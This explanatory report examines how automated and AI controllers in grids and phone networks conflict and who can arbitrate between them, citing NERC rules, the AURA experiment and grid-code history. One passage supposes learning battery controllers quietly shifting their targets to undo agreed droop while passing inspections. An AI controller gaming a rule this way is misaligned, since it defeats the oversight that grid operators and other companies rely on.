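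Hampson's settings for tap changers use both a tolerance and a delay. One transformer changes the voltage by about 137 volts per step. If its regulator tolerated an error of only 60 volts, a voltage that was 65 volts too low would trigger a step up, leaving it 72 volts too high, and the regulator would then step down again. Engineers call this hunting, and it happens when the tolerance is less than half a step. Hampson recommends three-quarters of a step, or 103 volts here. The regulator waits 60 seconds if the voltage is just outside the tolerance, but only 15 seconds if the error is twice as large.

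Neither rule works for every conflict. In the example of the two batteries, ignoring errors of up to 0.02 would stop both controllers from acting at a voltage of 1.00. A waiting time would only make them drift apart more slowly, because they conflict over different targets and not because of old information.

Unequal tolerances can also shift the work onto one owner. Hampson considers a second transformer with a tolerance of 123 volts next to the one with a tolerance of 103 volts. The regulator with the tighter tolerance always acts first, so the other would probably never change its tap. If the transformers belonged to different companies, the company with the looser setting would save wear on its own equipment by adding to the wear on the other's.

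### AURA, an arbiter for a 5G network

Natanzi and Tang tested these rules on two programs with opposing aims. Their 2026 paper, *Taming the Agentic RAN*, describes their arbiter, AURA, a small program that accepts or rejects other programs' proposed changes.

The test system was a single 5G cell with 51 resource blocks, the units of radio capacity that a base station shares out. It served two slices, parts of a network reserved for different services. Each slice had a quota of blocks, initially 22 for a service that needed quick responses and 18 for one that needed steady throughput. An energy-saving cap limited the total, initially to 48 blocks. If the quotas added up to more than the cap, the base station scaled both quotas down.

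Two programs, called agents, adjusted these numbers every five seconds:

- **The latency agent** added two blocks to the first slice's quota when its messages took longer than 18 milliseconds. It could also add two blocks to the other slice if its throughput fell below 8 megabits per second (Mbps).
- **The energy agent** lowered the cap by two blocks when the cell was using less than 72% of it, and raised it by two when use exceeded 92%.

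Natanzi and Tang argue that the agents form a loop. The latency agent enlarges its quota to keep some capacity spare, the energy agent treats the spare capacity as waste and lowers the cap, and the lower cap slows the messages again. Their measure of the loop's strength, g, is the product of two slopes: how much the latency agent's preferred quota changes with the cap, and how much the energy agent's preferred cap changes with the quota. If g is above 1 and the measurements are late, they predict a repeating swing of at least:

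step size × (delay ÷ time between actions, rounded up)

AURA makes the agents submit each change as a proposal and applies three checks:

1. **Feasible result:** the quotas must fit under the cap, the cap must not exceed 51 blocks, and the first slice must keep a minimum quota.
2. **Waiting time:** nobody may have changed the same number in the past 8 seconds. Natanzi and Tang estimated that a change takes about 7 seconds to show up in an agent's next decision.
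3. **Minimum change:** the proposal must change something by at least one block.

When proposals conflict, AURA prioritises those that restore a service guarantee such as latency, then those that improve throughput, then those that save energy. If it rejects a proposal, it sends the agent the reason.

Natanzi and Tang ran four set-ups five times each. Each run lasted six minutes and included two periods of heavier traffic. The table shows the averages, with swings measured after the first 40 seconds.

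| Set-up | Swing in the cap, in blocks | Swing in the first slice's quota, in blocks | Time the other slice was below 8 Mbps | Time the first slice was slower than 18 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 0.6% | 82.8% |
| Latency agent only | 0 | 19.0 | 55.0% | 81.7% |
| Both agents, no arbiter | 8.4 | 10.4 | 40.2% | 84.5% |
| Both agents with AURA | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.3% | 92.9% |

AURA nearly stopped the swings in the cap and protected the other slice from starvation, but the first slice's latency was worst under AURA.

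### How far the AURA results go

The experiment is weaker evidence of a conflict than it first appears, because Natanzi and Tang never ran the energy agent alone. They say the cap swings only when both agents run, but only the energy agent can move the cap, so it could not have swung without that agent. Traffic rose and fell during each run, so the energy agent might have moved the cap just as much by itself. The first slice's quota also swung less with both agents than with the latency agent alone.

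The results also fit the theory only loosely. With steps of two blocks, a delay of 7 seconds and an action every 5 seconds, the formula predicts swings of at least four blocks. During the second period of the test, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. Natanzi and Tang treat the movement in three runs as confirmation, but the cap moved by at least four blocks in only one, and they report no measured value of g.

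The starvation did not require a conflict either. The latency agent alone starved the other slice 55% of the time, more than the two agents did together. The remedy was mostly the feasibility check, which caused 537 of the 548 rejections. The waiting time caused the other 11, and the minimum change caused none because the agents always made two-block changes and the minimum was one. The experiment therefore supports a firm limit on what one program can take from another's service, but provides little evidence on whether waiting times prevent oscillation.

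The latency results are hard to interpret because the radio was simulated on a single server. Messages missed the 18-millisecond target more than 80% of the time even with no agents, so the latency agent had a reason to ask for more capacity during most of the test. When Natanzi and Tang fixed the quotas and cap at the values AURA had settled on, messages missed the target 87.0% of the time, which leaves about six percentage points unexplained. With only five runs, some of that could be chance. AURA also considers changing only one number at a time. Once the quotas fill the cap, the latency agent can get more capacity only if the cap rises too, and it cannot request both changes together.

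Natanzi and Tang only sketch their proof that AURA always reaches a stable, feasible state. The waiting time applies to each number separately, so the energy agent can change the cap a second after the quota changes, using measurements from before that change. This is a weakness because, according to the theory, the link between quota and cap causes the instability.

AURA also depended on a single operator, who controlled the checkpoint that every change passed through and chose the priority order. Companies that share a grid would first have to agree on who runs such a checkpoint. AURA's agents also declared the effects of their own proposals, and nothing checked those declarations against the actual results.

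### When the controllers learn

Natanzi and Tang used agents with fixed rules in the AURA experiment so that they could attribute any instability to the agents' interaction. They plan to test learned agents later, and expect AURA to work with them because it never examines how an agent decides. That is reasonable for the feasibility check, which rejects an excessive quota regardless of which agent proposes it. It is less convincing for the stability proof, which relies on each accepted change improving some objective, because an agent that is still exploring may make changes that improve nothing.

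Engineers can estimate the response slope of a trained model that no longer learns by slightly changing the measurements it receives and recording how it responds. But a few tests, or a simulation of the network, may miss the rare conditions in which the slope is steep. Further learning or an update can also push the product of the two controllers' slopes above 1 without either company noticing.

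Two learning controllers also change each other's training conditions as they adapt. Guarantees proved for one learner therefore do not simply carry over to several, as Belter and Głąbowski (2026) explain in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, a review of AI control in telecoms. Methods that look for conflicts in advance usually rely on known rules, which an opaque model does not provide. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision, such as the available capacity, and rechecking the decision when one of them changes. Their proposal is so far an outline and has not been tested experimentally.

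AI might also help to find conflicts. In *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) use one language-model agent to choose which control programs a phone network should run together. If performance then falls below the agreed level, a second agent diagnoses the type of conflict and advises the first on its next attempt. They have tried the system on a live network. AURA blocks some harmful changes before they take effect but cannot explain why the programs clash. Diagnosing a conflict after performance has fallen is more useful in a phone network, where an operator can try another combination of programs, than in a grid that might collapse within seconds.

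Learning could undo droop. Suppose the owner of the first battery rewards its controller for keeping the voltage close to 1.02. The controller might learn that raising its nominal target to 1.04 cancels some of the droop. The difference between the two outputs would then settle at 0.6 instead of 0.4. If the other controller similarly learned to lower its target to 0.94 while the first raised its own to 1.06, the difference would move towards 1.2, and both batteries would reach their limits again. Both would still have the agreed droop setting of 0.1, so an inspector who checked only that setting would find nothing wrong.

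## Who has the last word when operators disagree?

In North America, the reliability coordinator has the last word on how a region's grid runs from minute to minute. Grid companies and power plants must obey its instructions, with a few exceptions. In Europe, each national grid operator decides for its own area. But nobody has such authority over both a grid and the gas network that fuels its power plants. NERC's standards also do not yet require data centres to obey grid instructions.

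### The chain of command in North America

On a North American grid, transmission operators run the long-distance lines, balancing authorities match supply to demand, and the reliability coordinator ranks above both. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) quotes NERC rules that put every area under exactly one reliability coordinator, and every power plant and customer under exactly one balancing authority. One organisation can hold all three roles, as PJM does for its region, according to its letter to the US Energy Secretary, *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)* (Bryson, 2026).

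The duty to obey comes from NERC standard IRO-001-4, *Reliability Coordination*. To protect its area, a coordinator can act directly or issue an operating instruction, such as an order to reduce a plant's output. Transmission operators, balancing authorities, power plant operators and local grid companies must comply at all times, not only in emergencies. They may refuse only if they physically cannot carry out the instruction, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A companion standard, TOP-001, gives transmission operators and balancing authorities similar power over the companies below them.

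The company that receives an instruction is the first to judge whether an exception applies. If it cannot comply, it must tell the coordinator and be able to show auditors the safety rule, equipment limit or law it relied on. Companies keep voice recordings for 90 days and other records for a year as evidence.

Two coordinators can also disagree about whether there is an emergency. Under NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators*, the coordinator that identifies the emergency writes a plan and the others must carry it out, unless it would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. This favours the coordinator that detects danger, presumably because an unnecessary precaution usually does less harm than a missed emergency.

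However, the rule helps only if someone notices the problem. In Ohio in 2003, nobody with the authority to prevent the blackout understood the situation in time.

The list of companies that must obey also has gaps. An earlier version of IRO-001 covered energy traders, but NERC removed them because reliability coordinators do not direct traders. A battery's owner may have to obey because it counts as a power plant operator, but the firm whose software trades the battery's output does not have to.

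Data centres are not on the list either, although NERC plans to change that. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises an August draft of the standard CLO-002, which would require owners of large computational sites to comply with operating instructions. NERC's working group on large loads had asked for this requirement. The law firm Steptoe reports in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* that the group found several serious risks that the companies already under NERC's rules "cannot adequately address".

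FERC has the final say on the standards themselves. It can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular matter by a deadline, as FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) explains. Once FERC approves a standard, either FERC or NERC can enforce it.

### National operators decide in Europe

In the EU, regional coordination centres each serve several national grid operators. They calculate how much power can safely cross borders and check the operators' plans for overloads. EU Regulation 2019/943 lets them issue "coordinated actions" on those two tasks, which national operators must carry out unless this would breach their own security limits. On other matters the centres make recommendations, which a national operator can reject if it gives its reasons. National operators still make real-time decisions.

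The centres also investigate serious failures. The Iberian blackout was severe enough to require such an investigation, according to *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*, a notice from TSCNET, one of the centres. If the Spanish and French operators had disagreed that morning about cutting exports, no European body could have decided for them within minutes.

### Emergency orders for backup generators

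Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the US Energy Secretary can temporarily override the usual arrangements when a sudden rise in demand, or a shortage of electricity or equipment, creates an emergency. The Secretary can then order whatever generation, delivery or transmission of electricity they judge would best meet the emergency.

In 2026 the department used this authority to give PJM access to backup generators and batteries at data centres and other large sites, which PJM could not otherwise command. It issued at least six such orders for PJM's region. The first came during a winter storm in January, and the Department of Energy's Order No. 202-26-41 (2026) ran from 1 to 8 September. Each order let PJM call on backup power as a last resort, just before or during the highest level of energy emergency.

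PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) set out the steps for a shortage of power:

1. The day before, PJM declares a level 1 emergency and notifies the Energy Department.
2. PJM calls on customers who have agreed to reduce their demand, appeals to the public to save power and declares level 2.
3. PJM uses its remaining resources, but holds back from lowering the grid's voltage to reduce demand.
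4. PJM warns the owners of the long-distance lines, then tells them how much relief it needs from backup generators.
5. If that is not enough, PJM declares level 3 and prepares to disconnect ordinary customers.

In the fourth step, the request passes from PJM to the line owners, then to local grid companies and electricity suppliers, and then to the data centres. The line owners asked to send it through the account representatives who deal with each customer. PJM would move to level 3 once the line owners reported that they had tried to reach the data centres. PJM also advised data centres to watch for emergencies on its phone app. In June, PJM made the procedure part of its permanent manual, aiming to get backup power running within 15 minutes.

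PJM came close to using these powers in the summer. DiGangi (2026) reported in *PJM anticipates new peak demand record as heat wave tests power grid* that on 2 July PJM expected demand that could break its 2006 summer record of 165,563 MW. Conditions that evening "nearly compelled" PJM to call on backup generators, and the Department of Energy extended its order the next day. Grid companies in Florida did use backup generation in February, during three emergency orders for extreme cold, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

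Because a data centre might still fail to start its generators when asked, PJM's May application (PJM, 2026) asked the department to let grid companies disconnect data centres, which would make the centres switch to backup power automatically. Bryson repeated the request in June. The July order allows PJM to call on grid companies for help but does not mention disconnection. Cutting the supply would deliberately trigger the same equipment that took Virginia's data centres off the grid later that month. The drop in demand would help during a shortage, but grid companies would need to stagger the disconnections to avoid a similar jump in voltage and frequency.

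An air-quality permit that limits how long a diesel generator can run would normally be a valid legal reason not to run it. During the emergency, however, the July order requires owners to meet environmental requirements only as far as is feasible. The order exempts backup power at hospitals, emergency call centres, water works and gas pipelines, among others.

These orders give one official a great deal of authority, but only over electricity and only for a few days at a time. PJM wants a more lasting arrangement. In July it proposed a plan under which large customers across 13 states could have their power cut during shortages, according to *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026).

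### The Texas freeze of February 2021

The exemption for gas pipelines reflects a failure in which nobody had authority over both sides. In February 2021, a long freeze in Texas raised demand for heating while ice and cold disabled power plants and gas wells. ERCOT, the state's system operator, ordered local grid companies to disconnect customers because the whole grid might otherwise have collapsed. The order was justified, and the companies carried it out.

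However, some of the circuits the grid companies switched off supplied gas wells, processing plants and the compressors that push gas through pipelines. Many of these sites were not on the companies' lists of critical customers. Without electricity they delivered less gas, so gas-fired power plants had to reduce output. The electricity shortage then grew, and ERCOT needed more cuts.

Suppose a grid is short of 10,000 MW, and every 1,000 MW of cuts stops the gas supply for 200 MW of power plants. The first 10,000 MW of cuts would remove another 2,000 MW of generation, the next 2,000 MW of cuts would remove 400 MW, and so on. In total, the grid company would have to cut:

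10,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12,500 MW

If each 1,000 MW of cuts removed 500 MW of generation, the total would be 20,000 MW. The grid company could reduce that total by choosing other circuits, but only if it knew which circuits supplied the gas industry.

A joint report by FERC, NERC and regional staff in November 2021 found that freezing equipment reduced gas production more than power cuts did, so this loop was not the main cause of the disaster. But the power cuts were the cause that a better decision on the day could have avoided.

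The electricity industry has since changed its rules. FERC approved a new emergency standard, EOP-011-4, on 15 February 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *NERC News*. Transmission operators must now consider how disconnecting customers would affect the gas facilities that fuel power plants, according to FERC's *Order RD24-1-000*. The standard follows two recommendations from the 2021 report, to protect critical gas facilities from power cuts and to keep them out of schemes that pay customers to use less electricity in an emergency. Texas also passed a law in 2021 requiring officials to map the gas sites that power plants depend on.

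These changes tell grid companies which customers to spare, but they do not give anyone the power to settle a dispute between the two industries during an emergency. NERC's rules require only electricity companies to obey a reliability coordinator, so a coordinator that needs more gas for its power plants cannot order a gas producer to supply it. After another winter storm in December 2022, FERC and NERC staff called for legislation to set reliability rules for the gas network as well.

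### Instructions made for people

Operating instructions pass between people, usually by phone. NERC's glossary defines them as commands by operating personnel, so a signal from one program to another arguably does not count. System operators send automatic setpoints to many power plants, but the authority for these signals normally comes from market rules and contracts. The draft standard for data centres keeps the older person-to-person model. It would require a working voice connection between the grid operator and the data centre, and training for the data centre's staff in oral instructions.

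This is too slow for many of the conflicts described so far. Under EOP-011-4, a reliability coordinator that learns of an emergency has 30 minutes to notify the others in its area and its neighbours. Spain's grid collapsed in about 90 seconds. NERC's May 2026 alert on data centres concerned oscillations and losses of demand that happen in seconds and leave "little or no room for real-time responses" (American Public Power Association, 2026).

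Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, suggest matching human oversight to the time available and the consequences of a mistake. Software would act alone when it has to balance a grid within milliseconds. In steady operation, people would supervise and could take over. After a failure, a person would have to approve each important step in restoring service. In a crisis, people would set the AI's goals and limits, because AI can fail in situations unlike its training data. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information also impair people's judgement in a crisis.

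The scheme is sensible for one company, but fast cascades fall into two of its categories at once. The Iberian collapse was too quick for people to respond to, and the emergency plans were not designed for it. Sharma and Pursiainen accept that several kinds of oversight may have to operate together, which in this case means people must set the limits beforehand. They do not explain whose limits apply when two companies set different ones.

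Learning controllers make the exceptions to the duty to obey harder to apply. An engineer who refuses an instruction can point to a written limit on the equipment, but a model that has learned to avoid certain outputs may contain no such limit for an auditor to check. An owner might also argue that it physically could not comply because its staff had no way to override the software. Regulators could remove that excuse by requiring an override in every controller that can affect the grid.

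### Extending the system operator's authority

The simplest way to govern AI controllers would be to make their owners obey the system operator. The legal duty, the trained staff and the audits already exist, so lawmakers and regulators would mainly have to extend the duty to more companies. The company that owns a controller would be responsible for complying, and could not excuse itself by saying that its software had decided otherwise. A system operator such as PJM also owns none of the power plants or lines it directs, so it has less reason than most to favour one company.

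But the system operator is often a party to the dispute. If a British generator receives contradictory requests from the national operator and the local grid company, and the national operator is the arbiter, it would be judging its own request. The national operator's job is to keep the grid running, and it has no particular duty to weigh the harm to a phone network or a data centre's customers.

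It also lacks information about much of the equipment. In 2024, legal authority over Virginia's data centres would not have helped PJM without a right to know their settings, including the counters that kept them off the grid.

### A neutral program at the point of action

A software arbiter could check each order just before it reaches the equipment. Belter and Głąbowski argue that telecom networks need one because decisions that are acceptable individually can still conflict. They distinguish it from a digital twin, a simulation of the network that predicts what an action would do. The arbiter would have to decide whether to allow the action under current conditions, including what other controllers are doing.

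The arbiter is the only one of the four options that could compare orders from several companies within a second. It could also apply the same rules to everyone and keep a single record with one clock, which investigators in Spain badly needed. It would not have to analyse how each controller reached its decision. Simplex, an older design from aviation and other safety-critical fields, similarly pairs an advanced controller with a simpler one that takes over when it detects unsafe behaviour.

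Unlike the phone cell in the AURA experiment, a grid has no single checkpoint through which every order passes. A relay opens its circuit breaker directly, and waiting for a distant program to approve the order could leave a short circuit burning. Relays would have to stay outside the system, so the arbiter could manage batteries and flexible demand but not the devices that spread the blackouts in Ohio and Spain. For the equipment it did manage, every check would add some delay, and a fault in the arbiter could affect all the companies at once.

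The program would also be only as neutral as the people who set its priorities. Someone has to decide whether keeping a battery full matters more than avoiding an overloaded line, and be accountable if the result is bad.

### Letting the controllers work it out

In the position paper "Machina Sapiens", Li and colleagues want AI agents to settle conflicts among themselves. They object that existing methods fix each agent's objective and the rules of interaction in advance. Companies design their agents separately, so nobody can plan every interaction, and two agents that should compete one day may need to cooperate the next. Li and colleagues therefore want agents to adjust their own goals, compromise and form coalitions, guided by shared norms that change with experience.

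In one example, a norm discourages agents from hoarding a shared resource by subtracting a penalty from each agent's goal:

adjusted goal = original goal − α × amount of hoarding

Suppose a battery could earn 100 euros by holding back its energy until a shortage, or 80 euros by selling it steadily. If holding back counts as 10 units of hoarding and α is 1, the adjusted values are 90 and 80, so the battery still holds back. If α is 3, they are 70 and 80, so it sells steadily. The agents would learn to adjust α together.

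This approach could suit conflicts that happen every day and do little harm each time, such as those between batteries charging on a busy local line. The agents would use local information that no central body has, and they could adapt when a new company connected. Li and colleagues also allow for norms that are firm safety limits.

Having agents learn norms from feedback is much less suitable for preventing blackouts, because cascades are rare and one failure can kill people. Li and colleagues analyse whether the norms would stabilise using an equation in which the distance from a stable norm always shrinks. At a rate of 0.1 per day, half the distance would remain after about seven days. The equation assumes that agents move towards agreement, so it cannot show that real agents would. Even if they did, they might agree on something that benefits their owners and harms everyone else, such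 as keeping electricity prices high. If they failed to agree, no one would have the duty to step in.

### One authority for several industries

In Texas, a cross-sector authority could have required gas companies to identify their critical sites and grid companies to spare those sites from power cuts, and it could have settled any disagreement between them. Other networks also depend on each other. For example, phone networks need electricity and grid companies need communications. Each industry's regulator has little reason to study failures that start in its own industry but cause damage in another.

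Such a body would be the furthest from daily operations, so it would depend on the companies for information and know less about a power grid than a system operator does. During an emergency, another layer of approval could delay decisions that engineers already have the authority to make. The body would also need new laws, which in the US would have to divide authority between federal and state regulators. It would therefore be more useful for setting rules between emergencies than for giving orders during one.

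The table compares the four options.

| Possible arbiter | Speed | Information | Independence | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System operator | Minutes for spoken instructions, seconds for automatic signals | Wide view of the main grid, but little of local lines or customers' equipment | Often owns no power plants, but may be a party to the dispute | Strong over grid companies and power plants, pending for data centres, none over gas producers |
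| Neutral software | Possibly under a second | Every order that companies submit, plus a model of the effects | Depends on who owns it and sets its priorities | None until contracts or regulations create it |
| The controllers themselves | Fast once they have learned, but learning takes time | Their own local data and whatever others reveal | None, because the parties decide | No power to enforce an agreement |
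| Cross-sector authority | Days to years for rules | Reports from several industries | Potentially high | Needs new laws |

The bodies with legal authority act too slowly to settle the fastest conflicts, and the faster options have no authority of their own. When operators have minutes to act, there is little reason to exempt a company from a grid instruction because AI runs its equipment. In the first seconds of a conflict, a system operator can influence a controller only through limits that the controller's owner accepted before connecting it to the grid.

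## What can connection rules and tests settle in advance?

Connection rules settle in advance how equipment must behave during a disturbance, when events move too fast for anyone to give an order. These rules, also called grid codes or interconnection standards, set the technical conditions for connecting equipment to the grid. For example, they specify how long a solar plant must stay connected when voltage drops. Tests then check whether the equipment complies. But a rule can make thousands of devices do the same harmful thing at the same moment, and a test result applies only to the controller tested.

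### Germany's 50.2 Hz problem

Until 2011, German rules required solar systems on local low-voltage lines to disconnect when the grid's frequency rose to 50.2 Hz, a sign of surplus supply. One small generator switching off at that point helps a little, so the rule did no harm while there were few solar systems. By 2011, about 9,000 MW of solar could have switched off at once on a sunny day, according to *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economy and energy ministry. The reserves of the whole connected European grid could replace only about 3,000 MW.

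A modest surplus would then have become a large shortage, and frequency would have fallen. BMWi describes a second group of plants, mainly wind, biomass and small hydroelectric, that had a combined capacity of 27,000 MW and would have disconnected at 49.5 Hz. The first loss might therefore have set off the second.

Each inverter would have done what the rule required, so testing inverters one at a time could not reveal the danger. DNV's *The German 50.2 Hz problem* therefore recommends testing the whole system as well as its components.

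The replacement rule uses a form of droop. New solar systems reduce their output gradually as frequency rises from 50.2 to 51.5 Hz, according to VDE/FNN, the German engineering body that writes these rules. *Einordnung des Verhaltens dezentraler Erzeugungsanlagen bei Frequenzabweichungen* (Döring, Beier and colleagues, 2018) assumes a slope for such plants that would make output 20% lower at 50.7 Hz.

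Older systems needed a retrofit. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011) proposed the gradual reduction for about a third of them. The rest would still switch off abruptly, but at different frequencies depending on inverter type. If 6,000 MW of solar systems switch off in ten equal steps, each step removes 600 MW, which the reserves can cover.

FNN counted about 315,000 systems to retrofit, all above 10 kilowatts and in service since September 2005. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because remote maintenance often worked only on much larger systems. FNN expected the work to take three years. By August 2014, only about half of some 400,000 affected systems were ready. pv magazine (2014) attributed the delays to the number of grid companies, owners, installers and inverter makers involved. At the end of 2018, Döring and colleagues reported for the ministry that the 50.2 Hz work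 was complete. They put the whole solar programme at about 500,000 systems and 14,500 MW, including some larger systems with the 49.5 Hz problem.

FNN estimated the cost of the solar retrofit at 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly 200 to 560 euros per system, excluding the grid companies' administrative costs and the inverter makers' own costs. Choosing staggered thresholds in the original rule would have cost very little.

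The retrofit left some risky settings in place. Döring and colleagues estimated that small German plants with these settings could still be producing between 2,650 and 3,350 MW at once, while the European target was at most 3,160 MW. Only Germany and Italy had carried out retrofits by then. Grid operators in France, Belgium and the Czech Republic preferred to wait for the old inverters to wear out. In pv Europe, Bernd Engel, a professor of grid integration, rejects recent claims that German solar systems would still switch off en masse at 50.2 Hz. He seems to be right about most of them, although Döring and colleagues could not say how the staggered switch-offs would affect frequency in practice.

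### How IEEE 1547 reversed its priority

The main US standard for small generators, IEEE 1547, also began by telling them to leave. Its publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), changed the requirement in two steps, which NRECA (2018), the trade body for US electric cooperatives, sets out as follows:

| Edition | When voltage or frequency is abnormal | Controlling voltage |
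|---|---|---|
| 2003 | Must disconnect | Must not |
| 2014 amendment | May stay connected | May |
| 2018 | Must ride through | Must be able to |

The 2003 requirement protected the local network. If a grid company cuts off a damaged line and a rooftop solar system keeps feeding it, the line can injure repair workers. The system can also sustain a short circuit that the relays have just acted to clear. Disconnecting quickly prevents both problems, and the loss to the wider grid was trivial in 2003, when solar capacity was less than 1% of its 2020 level, according to NREL's *Study Sheds Light on New IEEE Standard 1547-2018 Categories* (2020).

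The priority reversed because the number of generators grew. A short circuit on a long-distance line can lower the voltage on local networks over a very large area (EPRI, 2021), and generators that disconnect at the first dip would all do so together. A change in frequency affects the whole grid at once, so a neighbourhood with few solar panels would lose them at the same moment as one with many.

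The 2018 edition still requires a generator to stop feeding a line that the grid company has cut off, normally within two seconds. An inverter therefore has to distinguish a brief dip from a dead line using measurements at its own terminals. The standard sets time limits to settle conflicts between the two duties.

The 2018 edition lets grid companies choose from a range of settings, so equipment that meets it may not behave as intended. NRECA (2019) gives cooperatives a guide to the settings that most closely reproduce the 2003 behaviour. A cooperative might reasonably want this because its own relays may rely on small generators disconnecting quickly. But if enough cooperatives choose those settings, the old danger returns even with new equipment. The standard is also voluntary until a state or grid company adopts it, according to EPRI's *Current Status of Equipment and Practices*.

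### Binding rules for large plants

IEEE 2800, published in 2022, covers larger solar, wind and battery plants that connect to the long-distance grid through inverters. It is voluntary too, but NERC borrowed its approach for a mandatory standard, *PRC-029-1* (2024), which sets how long a plant must stay connected and keep operating at different voltages and frequencies. The mandatory standard applies to inverter-based plants on the main grid, and to other inverter-based plants with a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes that connect at 60 kV or more.

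PRC-029-1 also requires a plant to stay connected through repeated voltage deviations unless there are more than four within ten seconds, as FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) explains. The reclosing sequence that tripped the Virginia data centres' counters in July 2024 produced no more than two voltage dips in any ten seconds, so it would not have reached that limit.

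This rule took a long time to adopt. FERC says the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016, and NERC described it in a dozen reports. FERC ordered a standard in October 2023. Drafts failed three ballots before NERC called a special conference and dropped the idea of going beyond IEEE 2800. FERC approved the standard in July 2025, and it took effect for plants on the main grid on 1 October 2026.

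Even then, if an existing plant's hardware cannot meet part of the requirements, its owner can ask for an exemption that lasts until the owner replaces the hardware. Like ERCOT's exemption for existing data centres, this keeps some of the old behaviour on the grid for years but avoids forcing usable plants to retire. A revised version, PRC-029-2, passed a ballot in July 2026 with 88% support, according to NYSRC's *NERC Standards Balloting Summary RRS 312* (2026). Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901* (2026) explains that the revision project considers whether to make allowances for plants that connect through direct-current links or take a long time to build.

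Owners also depend on inverter makers to change the settings. ReliabilityFirst is one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, and its *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) warns that qualified makers and contractors are scarce. NERC has therefore told its enforcement staff when they may be lenient. Plants that were running before April 2025 don't have to show that they rode through real disturbances until they have the equipment to record them.

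### Sealed models

Grid planners simulate controllers before a plant connects, because controllers that stay connected may still work poorly together. Makers keep their control code secret but supply a black-box model, a compiled program that engineers can run in a simulator but cannot read.

The alternative is a library model, a simplified set of published equations that an owner adjusts to resemble a particular plant. Under a standard that takes effect in 2028, owners may submit library models, their own models or both, according to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026). Library models are fast enough to simulate a whole region, but they leave out the quickest control actions. A good sealed model includes those actions because the maker builds it from the real code.

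To test several plants together, planners connect their sealed models to a detailed model of the local grid. They then simulate short circuits and line outages in steps of a few millionths of a second and look for swings that grow. They can also add a small ripple to the voltage at one frequency after another and record how much current each plant sends back. This allows them to estimate the strength of a loop without seeing any code. Suppose a plant answers a 1 kV ripple with 50 A of current, and the grid's impedance at that frequency is 24 ohms:

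50 A × 24 ohms = 1,200 volts, or 1.2 kV

The ripple comes back 1.2 times as large. If it also arrives in step with the original, it keeps growing.

An interaction of this kind damaged equipment in south Texas in October 2009. A fault disconnected a 345 kV line, leaving wind turbines connected to the grid only through a line with series capacitors, which grid companies install so that long lines can carry more power. Such a line has a natural frequency, in this case below 60 Hz, at which the current swings easily. The turbines' controllers amplified these swings, and the currents and voltages soon damaged both turbines and capacitors. The turbines had worked normally while the other line was in service, so a sealed model can reveal this danger only if somebody thinks to simulate that outage.

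Planners cannot simulate every combination of control modes and conditions. Ten plants with three control modes each have 59,049 combinations of modes alone, before accounting for different weather, outages or faults. A plant's sealed model may also come from an older version of the software than the plant runs. And if two models oscillate together, the planner can see the oscillation but cannot inspect either model to find the cause. Each maker can examine its own code but may find nothing wrong with it.

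FERC's order distinguishes verification, which compares a model's structure and settings with the design documents, from validation, which compares its behaviour with measurements from the real equipment. Sealed models are harder for outsiders to verify, so validating them matters more. Regional planners must compare their models with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months. A battery whose owner updates its software monthly could go through 24 versions between two comparisons.

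### Direct-current links from several makers

High-voltage direct-current links show how much work it takes to make controllers with secret designs work together. These links carry power over long distances or from offshore wind farms, with a converter at each end to change between alternating and direct current. In Europe one maker normally supplies both converters, so that company tunes both controllers and is responsible for the result.

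Grid companies now want to join direct-current links into networks, and they don't want to depend on one maker for decades. A direct-current network stores very little energy, so its voltage can change within milliseconds. Controllers from different makers would have to keep that voltage steady together.

InterOPERA, an EU-funded project that began in 2023, brings together grid companies, wind developers and competing converter makers, including Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova. Its partners are writing common requirements for what each converter must do at its connection point, while leaving the code inside to the maker. They plan to run the makers' sealed models together and then connect the physical control cabinets to a simulator that imitates the network in real time.

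The cabinets run the makers' actual control software, so testing them provides better evidence than testing a separate model. But the tests run in real time, which limits how many combinations the partners can try. The partners also need to agree beforehand on who must change a controller if two compliant ones oscillate, because the common requirements may not identify either maker as responsible.

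### A digital twin that can be wrong

Phone networks can also use this kind of simulation in daily operation. An arbiter can test each possible decision on a digital twin before choosing one. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when the twin no longer matches the network.

In their simulation, an energy-saving program wants one cell to transmit at 0.01 watts, and a coverage program wants about 40 watts. The arbiter can choose either value or one of 19 levels in between. It scores each level by the network's total data rate, in Mbps, minus a penalty for the power used. The arbiter applies the level that the twin predicts will score best, measures the real score and updates a running average of the twin's error:

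new average = 0.7 × old average + 0.3 × latest error

If the average reaches 1, the arbiter stops following the twin and uses the level with the best score it has measured so far. A steady error of 2 triggers this switch after two steps, as the average reaches 0.6 after the first and 1.02 after the second. A steady error of 0.9 never triggers it.

Almohammedi and colleagues then made the twin overestimate the neighbouring cells' power by up to ten times. With the largest error and a low energy penalty, an arbiter that always trusted the twin achieved about 53 Mbps, while their own arbiter achieved about 64 Mbps. The next table shows the average loss across all error sizes and energy penalties, where 0 is the best possible choice and 1 is the worst.

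| Method | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Follow the twin until its error is too large | 0.017 |
| Always grant the energy-saving request | 0.046 |
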